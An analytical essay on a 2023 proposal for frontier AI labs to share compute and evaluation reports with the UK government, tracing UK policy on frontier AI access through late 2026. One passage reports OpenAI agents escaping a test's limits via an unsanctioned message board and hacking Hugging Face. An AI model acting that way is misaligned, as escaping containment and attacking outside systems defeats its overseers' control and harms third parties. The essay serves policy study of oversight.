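# Nikhil Mulani's proposal for AI labs to share information with the UK government

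## Why did Mulani and Whittlestone want AI labs to report to the UK government?

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that people can apply or adapt to many tasks. A few companies, called frontier labs, build the most capable ones, and governments have often learned what a new model can do only when the public did. In June 2023, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone suggested how the British government could learn sooner. Labs would voluntarily report on the compute and capabilities of their most advanced models to the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a government unit, starting before a model's training and continuing after its release. Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Evidence on capabilities would come from capability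 evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things its developer never intended.

Mulani has advised the US and UK governments on AI policy, built machine learning systems at technology companies, and led AI policy in the strategy office of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. He also founded Augur, a research firm that monitors and forecasts changes in the AI supply chain. In 2023, Whittlestone was head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank focused on extreme risks. She had earlier helped direct a Cambridge research programme on the future of AI, according to *Jess Whittlestone*, a profile published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). TIME described her as alert to the conflicts of interest facing AI safety researchers in industry. GovAI published the proposal as a blog post, with a notice that such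 posts give their authors' views, not its own.

### What the government could see in spring 2023

Until shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, labs had published the compute and design details of large models when they released them. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, its hardware, its training compute and how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. It did say it would privately share more with additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those reasons against the scientific value of openness.

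On 29 March 2023 the UK government published a white paper setting out its policy plans, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles to AI, at first without any new law. Ministers thought it "premature" to regulate foundation models specifically, because doing so might stifle innovation and slow adoption. But they promised to make large language models, the foundation models that work with text, a core focus of their monitoring. One option was to track the compute used in training, which "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". Companies would be legally bound to meet such requirements. The government conceded that it would learn less from this about who held powerful models if open-source development spread, and it asked the public whether measuring compute could be a governance tool.

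The government's white paper raised the idea of compute reporting eleven weeks before Mulani and Whittlestone published their proposal, and they quote the passage in support of it. That support is not independent, because a footnote to the white paper's discussion of compute cites *Future of compute review*, evidence submitted by Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2022), whose authors included two Anthropic employees. The submission had already argued that a government can monitor compute more easily than data, algorithms or talent. The white paper does show that officials had read the argument and thought it worth consulting on.

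On 12 June 2023, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. A week later, The Next Web reported in *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) that it was still unclear what kind of data the companies had pledged to share. Mulani and Whittlestone, who published in the same week as the speech, welcomed the pledge but pointed out that the parties had yet to put it into practice. They also doubted that early access alone would give the government a thorough or long-range view.

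### The foresight gap

Mulani and Whittlestone say the government cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming and so cannot prepare for them. They call this a "foresight gap". They are concerned about how continued progress could affect politics, cyberattacks, biotechnology and critical infrastructure. Their argument does not depend on the models of 2023 being dangerous, which they acknowledge experts disagree about. They cite Jen Easterly, then director of the US cybersecurity agency, who worried in particular that governments lacked the tools to monitor new AI capabilities and respond to them.

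Mulani and Whittlestone argue that AI capabilities grow faster than a government can design and carry out policy, so governments make policy in a rush after each launch, as they say happened after ChatGPT. Their only evidence for this rush is a footnote citing reactions from privacy regulators and education officials. This evidence is weak because it shows officials reacting to a product that was already out, but doesn't show whether they would have done better with advance notice.

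The British government's own conduct is better evidence. In its white paper, it conceded that language models had developed "beyond expectations" over the previous four years, and presented a new Foundation Model Taskforce chiefly as a way to build national capability and reap the benefits of the technology. By 12 June, Sunak was presenting £100 million for the taskforce as money for safety research and announcing that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. This change of emphasis, in under eleven weeks, looks like a government catching up, though it is hard to say whether it was panicking or just being responsive.

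However, the AI Council, an independent panel that advised the government, had alerted ministers to foundation models in a memo in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In its follow-up briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), the council stressed that policymakers needed "insights and expertise from the frontiers of AI development". This fits Mulani and Whittlestone's diagnosis fairly well, since ministers had general advice that the technology mattered but no regular source of facts about the next model.

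Mulani and Whittlestone argued that the government could not simply rely on what labs published because public information was getting scarcer, and GPT-4 is their one example. Later measurements do not show a steady decline in disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average in October 2023 was 37. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that it rose to 58 in the 2024 edition and then fell to 40. The three averages are not strictly comparable, because the first edition covered ten developers and the second fourteen, while the 2025 researchers added new indicators and scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Part of the fall may come from a harder test and a different set of companies.

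For this proposal, the averages matter less than what companies disclosed on each subject. In 2025, training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about, so the premise has held up well there. It needs restating for evaluations of capabilities and risks, which companies tended to publish, though with little about their methods. A government that asked for these evaluations privately would benefit mostly by getting them earlier and learning more about how the lab ran the tests.

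Mulani and Whittlestone expect the delay between building a capability and announcing it to grow, because labs are adopting more checks before release. A lab that spends longer testing a model for danger is behaving responsibly, but it also lengthens the period in which only the lab knows what it has made. Mulani and Whittlestone offer no figures, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an example in March 2023 on the On with Kara Swisher podcast episode *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4 & the A.I. Arms Race* (2023). In Podchaser's transcript, Altman recalls that OpenAI had GPT-4 "done for a long time" before releasing it, and that this was something of an open secret in Silicon Valley. If so, people in the industry knew about the model well before its release, and a government without contacts there had no reliable way to find out.

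### Were the labs willing?

A voluntary scheme needs willing companies. Mulani and Whittlestone write that "lab leaders" have said they would share sensitive details with policymakers, and urge the government to accept the offer. Their footnote quotes Altman from the same interview, but his full answer is stronger than the part they quote. He said the government should have insight into the capabilities of OpenAI's latest models, "released or not", into its audits and data collection, and into its internal roadmap documents when it starts a big training run. He also spoke of "government auditors sitting in our buildings". The question was about regulation in America, so treating his reply as an offer to Britain requires a small inference, which Mulani and Whittlestone do not mention.

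OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published shortly before GPT-4 came out, called it important for "major world governments" to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023) asked the government to explore compulsory reporting of very large training runs, and Girish Sastry, an OpenAI employee, put his name to it. Whittlestone and her colleagues proposed starting with a voluntary pilot, which they believed several companies would join. The evidence that OpenAI was willing to report is therefore good, and Anthropic staff co-wrote the 2022 submission. The evidence for Google DeepMind is the June pledge.

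These were only public statements, and it is easy for a company to support oversight before anyone has asked it for a particular document. Altman, at least, has continued to support it. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he confirmed that the Trump administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model under a voluntary process ("But we of course did it") and said that close work with the American and British safety institutes would become more important. The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders cannot compare what labs share with what Mulani and Whittlestone proposed.

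Mulani and Whittlestone could have said more about whether labs would be willing to report, because they interviewed people who work at them. They held three rounds of interviews. The first was with policy researchers, including some at GovAI and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre. The second was with British officials from the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Government Office for Science, the Foreign Office, the competition regulator and the culture department. The third was with staff at frontier labs. These were the right sorts of people to consult, but the post does not give the number of people interviewed, name the labs, or include any of the answers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the lab staff liked the idea or which details they would have refused to give. This is the most important omission from the post, because any lab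 could decline to join the scheme.

### What early information could and could not do

Mulani and Whittlestone conclude from these premises that the government should ask for information early and at regular intervals, in "training run reports" that a lab would update from the planning of a model until after its release. I think the conclusion mostly follows, but one weakness is that a lab can give the government only as much foresight as it has itself.

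Whittlestone and her co-signatories wrote in their 2023 response that the most advanced systems tend to have capabilities that are hard to predict. OpenAI wrote in its statement on planning that most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far. Altman told Swisher that the government ought to see, among other things, what the company expects to happen, which he added "may be totally wrong". A report made before training starts could give the planned compute, from which officials might judge the pace of progress and perhaps the rough scale of the next advance. But they could not reliably learn from it whether the model would be able to write working malware. They would need evaluations of a partly or fully trained model for that. This is a reason to want repeated reports and to expect less from the earliest one.

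The white paper gives some reason to doubt that the reports would have led ministers to make better policy. The government already believed that language models were advancing rapidly and might create unforeseen risks, that a defect in one model could quickly spread to every product built on it, and that no single regulator was likely to cover these models. It still held back from specific regulation because it feared this would harm innovation. A figure for training compute would hardly have changed that judgement, but an evaluation showing that a particular unreleased model could help with a serious cyberattack might have.

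In Swisher's interview, Altman wondered what regulators were doing if they had failed to catch the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank, which had collapsed that month. He was told that they had caught it and given warnings but had not acted. Mulani and Whittlestone's plan could fail in the same way. Their experts would study the reports and send recommendations around government, where other people would have to decide to act. Mulani and Whittlestone offer no example of a government that made better AI policy because it knew more in advance, though there were probably few to find in mid-2023.

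Mulani and Whittlestone can fairly claim that some useful responses are impossible without notice. Planning for a security incident and drafting a technical standard both take time. They hoped labs would first report at least a month before training began, so that the government would have all of training and pre-release testing to prepare for the public launch. For a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI spent many months preparing for release after building it, that is long enough to write a contingency plan and recruit a few specialists, but probably not to pass an Act of Parliament.

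## How would the information-sharing scheme have worked?

A lab would send the Office for Artificial Intelligence several versions of its training run report, each with more information than the last. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted reports only on new foundation models above "some level of compute usage or general-purpose capability", but they did not specify the level. Planned compute would have to trigger the first report, because nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. Mulani and Whittlestone may have expected the pilot to help set the level, since they hoped standards bodies would use its findings to develop compute and capability benchmarks for sorting models into legal categories.

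### What a lab would report

Mulani and Whittlestone compare the training run report to a model card, a summary that a developer publishes when it releases a model. Half of the report covers capability evaluations. In it, the lab describes what the model is for and how it scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of the tasks it should perform. The lab also reports in full the evaluations it has run and their results, including tests of whether the model has harmful tendencies, such as bias or deceptiveness, or dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, designing weapons or spreading copies of itself. It describes the size and scope of the testing, who took part and what safeguards were in place. Officials would need these details to interpret a finding of no dangerous capability, because a brief test by a few people could easily miss one.

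The other half would cover compute. The lab would report the total number of operations, the training time, the number and type of chips, how it had networked them, where they were and which company provided them. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted this information to help officials forecast capabilities, follow changes in efficiency and judge how quickly policy had to change. They also suggested adding energy use, to help assess the effect on the climate.

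Labs would find the compute half easy to fill in, because they have to budget for compute before they train anything. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, Our World in Data, 2026) makes the same point and argues that companies should publish their training compute. Without such figures, people rely on outside estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

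### When reports would be due

Labs would report before training, periodically during it, and before and after deployment. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the first report at least a month before training if possible, and the pre-deployment report at least a month before release. They did not set an interval for reports during training.

Suppose a lab tells officials that it plans to train a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days from 1 March and release it on 1 September. Suppose also that each chip sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, as opposed to the maker's advertised peak. Over 2,160 hours, the run would use 43.2 million chip-hours. Multiplying that by 3,600 seconds per hour and by the sustained rate gives about 6.2×10²⁵ FLOP.

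| Version of the report | What officials would know |
|---|---|
| 1 February, a month before training | The planned chips, site, provider and total of 6.2×10²⁵ FLOP; what the model is for; no test results |
| Mid-April, halfway through training | Compute so far (21.6 million chip-hours and 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP if the run is on schedule); results of any tests on the partly trained model |
| 1 August, a month before release | Final compute; results of all tests so far; who ran them and with what safeguards |
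| After 1 September | Results of later tests; problems that users have found |

The last row is a guess, because Mulani and Whittlestone don't say what a lab would add after deployment. In this example, officials get seven months' notice of the release, but only one month with the full results.

Officials could also check the compute figures against one another. Dividing the total by the number of chips and the seconds of training gives the effective rate of 4×10¹⁴. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a lab using H100s would be getting about 40% of the peak, which is typical. If the lab had named the older A100, whose peak is about 3.1×10¹⁴, the figures could not all be right. Officials would then ask whether the lab had used more chips, trained for longer or counted lower-precision arithmetic.

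The April version would also show whether the run was on schedule. If the lab reported 19.4 million chip-hours by then instead of 21.6 million, the run would be a tenth behind plan and the release might slip. Energy use would help too, because the site's electricity supplier could confirm it. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would draw 28 megawatts and use about 60 gigawatt-hours over the run.

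*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easy to measure, report and verify. The example supports this for honest mistakes and clumsy misreporting. But a lab that left out a second data centre, or a later round of training, could still submit figures that agreed with one another. To detect the omission, officials would have to ask someone else, such as the company that provides the lab's chips, and a voluntary scheme would give them no power to demand an answer.

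### Why early access would not be enough

Around the time of the August report, the lab might also let officials use the finished model, as three companies had pledged to do in June 2023. Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons why this could not replace the reports. Labs ran some evaluations that the government lacked the staff or expertise to repeat. Using a model does not reveal some facts, such as where the lab trained it and on how many chips. And reports can arrive before the model is finished.

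The first reason depended on how little testing the government could do in 2023, and it has weakened since Britain set up an institute that tests models itself. The other two reasons hold however skilled the government's testers are. Timing is the strongest reason. In the invented example, reports would let officials start work in February, rather than in August with early access alone.

### Who would read the reports

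Mulani and Whittlestone proposed a team of one policy manager and two subject-matter experts. The experts might come on secondment through a government exchange programme, or from research groups that already worked with the government. GovAI offered to take part in secondments or help arrange them.

Three people could handle the number of reports. If three labs each trained two large models a year and sent five versions of each report, the team would receive 30 documents a year. The range of subjects is a bigger problem, because the evaluations would cover hacking, biology, weapons and machine learning itself, and the team's two experts could not judge all of those well. They would have to consult specialists elsewhere in government, which is awkward when the reports are secret.

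The authors' first choice to host the scheme was the Office for Artificial Intelligence. They also considered the Foundation Model Taskforce and a more independent body modelled on the Cyber Security Information Sharing Partnership, through which the National Cyber Security Centre and companies exchange warnings about threats. They did not compare the three in detail. The Office was close to the people writing AI policy, while a body like the cyber partnership might have won companies' trust more easily.

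Only a few trusted members of the team would see unredacted reports. The government and the labs would agree a protocol on who could pass each piece of information to whom. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest modelling this on the Traffic Light Protocol used by the US cybersecurity agency, in which the sender labels information with a colour. Red, for instance, restricts it to named recipients, while green lets recipients share it within their professional community. Later, software could enforce these rules by letting an official see the answer to a permitted question without seeing the data behind it.

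The team would send out recommendations instead of the reports themselves. Mulani and Whittlestone list three groups of recipients:

- Standards and advisory bodies, including the AI Standards Hub, the British Standards Institution and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, would use them in writing technical standards.
- Regulators, including the members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, would use them in guidance on transparency and good practice.
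- Security and scientific advisers, including the National Security Council and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, would use them to plan for misuse and accidents.

Academic and other outside organisations could comment on the recommendations. This is a sensible way to stop three officials and a few companies from settling policy among themselves, but it makes it harder to keep the labs' information confidential. For example, a recommendation to prepare for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals by September would reveal something about an unreleased model, even if it named no lab. The team would often have to choose between a vague recommendation that is safe to circulate and a specific one that people can act on.

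### How much can compute reveal?

Forecasting capabilities from compute becomes harder as labs learn to get the same capability from less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that this is commonly called algorithmic progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) starts from an earlier finding that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. It estimates that the fall in 2023–2025 was between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

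At these rates, a lab could match the model from the invented 6.2×10²⁵ FLOP run a year later with about 2×10²⁵ FLOP at the slow rate, 4×10²⁴ at the middle rate and 10²⁴ at the fastest. The higher rates come from a line one analyst drew through the most efficient models, and they describe how fast labs catch up with a level others have already reached, not how fast the frontier advances. Even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, a fixed reporting threshold would be badly out of date within three years.

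In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been so fast that training compute was no longer a sufficient indicator of capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). California and New York use that figure to decide which models count as frontier models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 adds in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research.

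In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models leaves room for the strongest ones to have used more than 10²⁶, and guessed that they had. Nesov may well be right, but officials who wanted to hear about nearly all the important models would still need a threshold below 10²⁶. This hurts Mulani and Whittlestone's scheme less than it hurts a treaty, because they needed compute mainly to decide which models to ask about and to help interpret the answers, not to find hidden data centres.

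Algorithmic progress makes compute figures more useful, provided that officials also have test results. If a lab's next model scores much higher on the same tests with the same compute, officials learn that the lab's methods have improved. Bachler and colleagues explain that progress from know-how could leave governments little time to react, whereas progress that depends on new chip factories and power stations is slower because those take years to build.

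The total compute for one training run leaves out much of a lab's compute use. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs also need it for experiments, for making artificial training data and for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic chose its compute allocation as one of three measures to publish. A modern training run report should probably include compute allocation too, since a lab could be speeding up sharply without any of its runs getting bigger.

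Officials could also ask for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in November 2026 as a measure labs could share. A staff member at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, thought it much better than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A lab could report it before reinforcement learning begins, which would suit the versions due during training.

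But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests, as 机器之心 reports. Officials would not have seen that rise coming from either compute or loss, so the evaluations are the more important half of the report.

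### Leaks and unwelcome results

Mulani and Whittlestone took the risk of leaks seriously, since a competitor could copy what it learned from a leaked report and a criminal could exploit it. They argued that a small government unit with strict security would be unlikely to leak, but offered no evidence for this. Secondments would also add to the risk, because an expert who had read several labs' plans would eventually return to their usual employer.

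METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This shows that the material is worth stealing, but it also supports Mulani's proposal, because Anthropic let METR see privately what it would not let METR publish. A lab that trusts an outside evaluator on those terms might also trust a government team, if the team had equally clear rules about redaction.

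A second worry was that if labs had to report test results, they might avoid tests that could reveal something bad. Mulani and Whittlestone suggested giving labs specific assurances about how the government would use the information, and thought that protection from liability "could also conceivably be worthwhile". They did not draft either, and the wording would matter. If the government promised never to act against a lab because of a report, it might learn of a serious danger and be unable to act on it. A narrower promise, not to use a lab's own report as evidence when seeking a fine, would remove much of the reason to avoid testing and leave officials free to warn hospitals or ask for a delay.

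Each lab would have to describe the scale of its testing in its report, so a lab that had skipped tests that might produce awkward results would have to admit it or lie. Officials could also compare reports from several labs and notice if one had run no tests for cyberattacks while its competitors had run dozens.

### Voluntary or compulsory?

In a footnote, Mulani and Whittlestone warn that mandatory or redundant reporting "may reduce the amount and quality of information" that labs share. This is partly why they proposed voluntary reports to a single body. Their concern is plausible, since a company that shares by choice may explain its doubts, while one under a legal duty may have its lawyers write the shortest acceptable answer. But they cite no case where this happened, and a voluntary scheme has the weakness that the lab with the most to hide can stay out.

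The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Paper launch*, a 2023 post announcing the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, goes further. It recommends working towards mandatory reporting, as is common in financial services, for companies that train models above a compute threshold, and a power to audit them. It argues that governments cannot rely on voluntary compliance with safety standards because industry has too many competing incentives, and its author expects some form of licensing to be needed.

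The first-person post appears to be Whittlestone's, so it is not evidence of Mulani's view. Its author contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which GovAI lists among Whittlestone's publications, and describes the information-sharing proposal as another recent paper in which "we" made recommendations.

A voluntary pilot followed by a legal duty would reconcile most of this. Whittlestone and other researchers had recommended that order earlier in 2023. The pilot would show officials which figures they use and which questions labs can answer, so Parliament would not have to guess when it wrote the duty.

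However, if compulsion makes labs less forthcoming, as the footnote suggests it might, it will do so even after a pilot. The best solution is probably to compel labs to share only information that leaves little room for evasion, such as total compute, the number of chips, and the list of dangerous-capability tests with their results. Labs could continue to share their forecasts, doubts and unfinished findings voluntarily. They might still hold back during the pilot for fear that anything they volunteered would later become compulsory, so officials would do well to announce at the start which items they intend to put into law.

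## What has the UK done about access to frontier AI information since 2023?

The British government built an institute that tests models itself, rather than setting up a reporting pilot. It relied on labs to give access voluntarily, and began seeking legal powers in October 2026. By then it had a much larger team of experts than Mulani and Whittlestone had suggested, and those experts could use some models before release. But it received far less advance notice of training and far less data on compute, which were the distinctive parts of the 2023 proposal.

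### A testing institute instead of a reporting office

On 27 October 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a collection of practices that labs might adopt. Its section on model reporting and information sharing suggested that labs disclose details of individual models as well as their general safety processes, and that they give governments some details too sensitive to publish. This is close to the idea of a training run report. But the department offered the document as a point of reference, not as policy, so labs were not required to follow it and had not committed to doing so.

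The following week, Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce. Mulani and Whittlestone had named the taskforce as a possible home for their scheme. The department soon absorbed their first choice, the Office for Artificial Intelligence, into its AI policy directorate. Under its founding document, AISI would test advanced models, do safety research, and voluntarily exchange information with companies and other governments. The government said from the start that AISI would not be a regulator.

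At Bletchley, several governments and leading labs also backed government testing of new models before and after release. In a statement carried by Wired-Gov, a House of Commons committee later described this as an agreement "that developers would submit new models" to AISI. The summit's own statement was looser, with no deadlines or list of models.

In spring 2024, Politico reported that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. Computer Weekly reported that the committee raised this in May and called on the next government to publicly name any developer that withheld a model. Naming companies requires no new law, but AISI would have been shaming companies it still had to ask for access.

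### Promises and delays, 2024–2025

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul, in May 2024. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, which is roughly the timetable Mulani and Whittlestone had wanted for reports. This promise did not include telling the British government about those risks. The companies said they would share details unsuitable for publication with trusted actors, including "their respective home governments", which for OpenAI and Anthropic means the US government. Google DeepMind's home government is less clear, because the company has its headquarters in London but its parent company is American.

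Access improved. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published tests they had run on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1 before release. In February 2025, the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and signed a non-binding memorandum with Anthropic. It signed another with OpenAI in July, and Google DeepMind agreed a wider research partnership with AISI in December. OpenAI's memorandum included a programme for sharing technical information with AISI, which might in practice cover much of what a training run report would contain. None of these agreements publicly committed a lab to report its planned compute or give notice before training a model.

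The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro showed how much the promises left unsettled. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. According to TIME, Google said it had given AISI the model, but only after releasing it. Google maintained that it was honouring its commitments and that outside testers had checked the model.

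The critics had the stronger argument about the purpose of early access, because AISI could not warn anyone about a model before release if it received the model afterwards. It is harder to say whether Google broke its word, because the Seoul text required companies to explain how, if at all, governments were involved in assessing their models, but did not require them to give AISI every model. A company could therefore arguably keep the commitment while giving the government nothing before launch, which makes the commitment a poor basis for foresight.

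Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and ministers said a bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The government did not introduce the bill, and the Guardian reported in early 2025 that ministers were delaying it partly to align with the Trump administration.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued for a narrow bill on frontier safety. It recommended that Parliament delegate technical decisions because rules on thresholds, model access and reporting formats would quickly become outdated. It also recommended making AISI an independent body but not a regulator, since enforcement powers would threaten its standing as a trusted source of technical advice. This is a serious objection to giving one institution both roles, but a law could still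 require labs to admit AISI's testers and have another body punish refusals.

In April 2026, the government still wanted to regulate nearly all AI at the point of use, so the rules would mostly fall on whoever used a system in, say, a hospital or a bank, rather than on the company that built it. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, explained this in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI's role was to build up evidence on the risks. Regulating use may work for a faulty diagnostic tool, but it gives officials no right to know about a model that nobody outside the lab is using yet.

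### How the cyber bill became an AI bill

The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was introduced to protect essential services, such as energy and water, from cyberattacks. In committee in February 2026, MPs considered an amendment on reporting AI-related incidents. The minister replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that the government was dealing with AI risks elsewhere, including through AISI, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The amendment's sponsor withdrew it.

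By July, critics in Parliament were saying that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*). That same month, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about this, asking what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance*).

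The agents did their damage during a test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a product would not have covered it. Officials would have wanted to know what OpenAI was testing, how it was contained, and whether anything similar had happened before. The report Mulani and Whittlestone proposed for the training stage could have included some of this information, though they designed it more for evaluation results than for accidents.

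Howse (2026) reported the same day, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. On 23 September, Narayan (2026), now AI minister, told another Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### The measures of 12 October

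In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) argued that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" developing advanced AI to assess and manage its risks. The measures in the statement included a wider programme to strengthen the government's cyber defences with frontier AI, and plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. Two other measures had more to do with information.

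The first was AISI's access to models. Narayan said the government had worked with the labs and the US government in the preceding weeks to "retain" pre-release access to the most powerful models. The word suggests that Britain had been at some risk of losing that access. AISI, with more than 100 technical specialists, was now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan did not say whether AISI had begun testing that model before its release, or what Google had told AISI about how it was trained.

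AISI later used such access to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off. In December 2026, it reported that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Officials could not have learned this from a compute figure, but the tests did not show how much compute OpenAI had used, what it had changed in training or what it planned to train next.

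The second item was the reporting of near misses, incidents that could have caused serious harm but did not. The government said it would consider this as part of the cyber bill's regime. Narayan promised to consult "the operators who would need to deliver" any new measures, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gave hospitals and utilities as examples of the services the government wanted to protect. It is therefore unclear whether a lab would have to report a near miss that happened at the lab, or whether only an operator such as a hospital would have to report one it noticed in its own systems. The lab's report would be much more useful for foresight, because the model involved may be months from release.

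The government also promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help verify companies' claims about how they developed and tested their models. The 2023 scheme was weak on verification. In October the government still had no verification system to announce, but said more details would follow in the coming months.

In the Cabinet Office's announcement, Narayan also told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though no British law obliged them to comply.

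### What the new clause could compel

On 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, the government tabled an AI amendment to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and require them to run their own tests, with sanctions for those that refused. Both descriptions may be right, since the government would need some power to look inside a company to investigate an incident properly.

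The powers would reach an AI developer through its customers. If an energy company or data centre used a model, or something built on an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), Smith says the developer could come within the bill's scope as a critical supplier. This would make the clause quite different from the training run report:

| Part of the 2023 proposal | Britain's voluntary arrangements | The new clause, on Smith's account |
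|---|---|---|
| Notice before training | No public commitment | Doubtful, because a planned model has no customers |
| Evaluation results | AISI's own tests, plus whatever labs choose to share | Government could test, or order the developer to |
| Compute figures | No public commitment | Perhaps, if an inspection covered them |
| Direct access | Yes, when a lab agrees | Yes, through testing powers |
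| Legal force | None | Sanctions for refusal |

The first row depends on a point that lawyers could dispute. If a British electricity company's use of a lab's current model makes the lab a critical supplier, officials might claim a right to inspect the lab's work on the next model, because the company will probably move to it. The lab could answer that it does not yet supply the unfinished model to anyone. A legal power tied to essential services is strongest once a model is in use, whereas Mulani and Whittlestone wanted the first report a month before training began. A power to inspect also differs from a regular duty to report, because officials must already know enough to decide when an inspection is worthwhile.

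According to Telecompaper, the government's changes to the bill would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted a protocol, agreed with the labs, on who could pass on each piece of information. A list of approved countries is cruder, but it would rule out some of the recipients a lab would worry about most.

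Smith accepts that AI risks are real and that the government has a role in reducing them, but objects to how much discretion the clause gives ministers and to how the government introduced it. The government added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. The second objection is stronger because a minister had told MPs, before they examined the bill in committee, that it was not focused on AI, so they had little reason to debate how far a power over AI companies should extend.

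The government planned to consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation. Companies would therefore get another chance to comment, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject such rules, not amend them.

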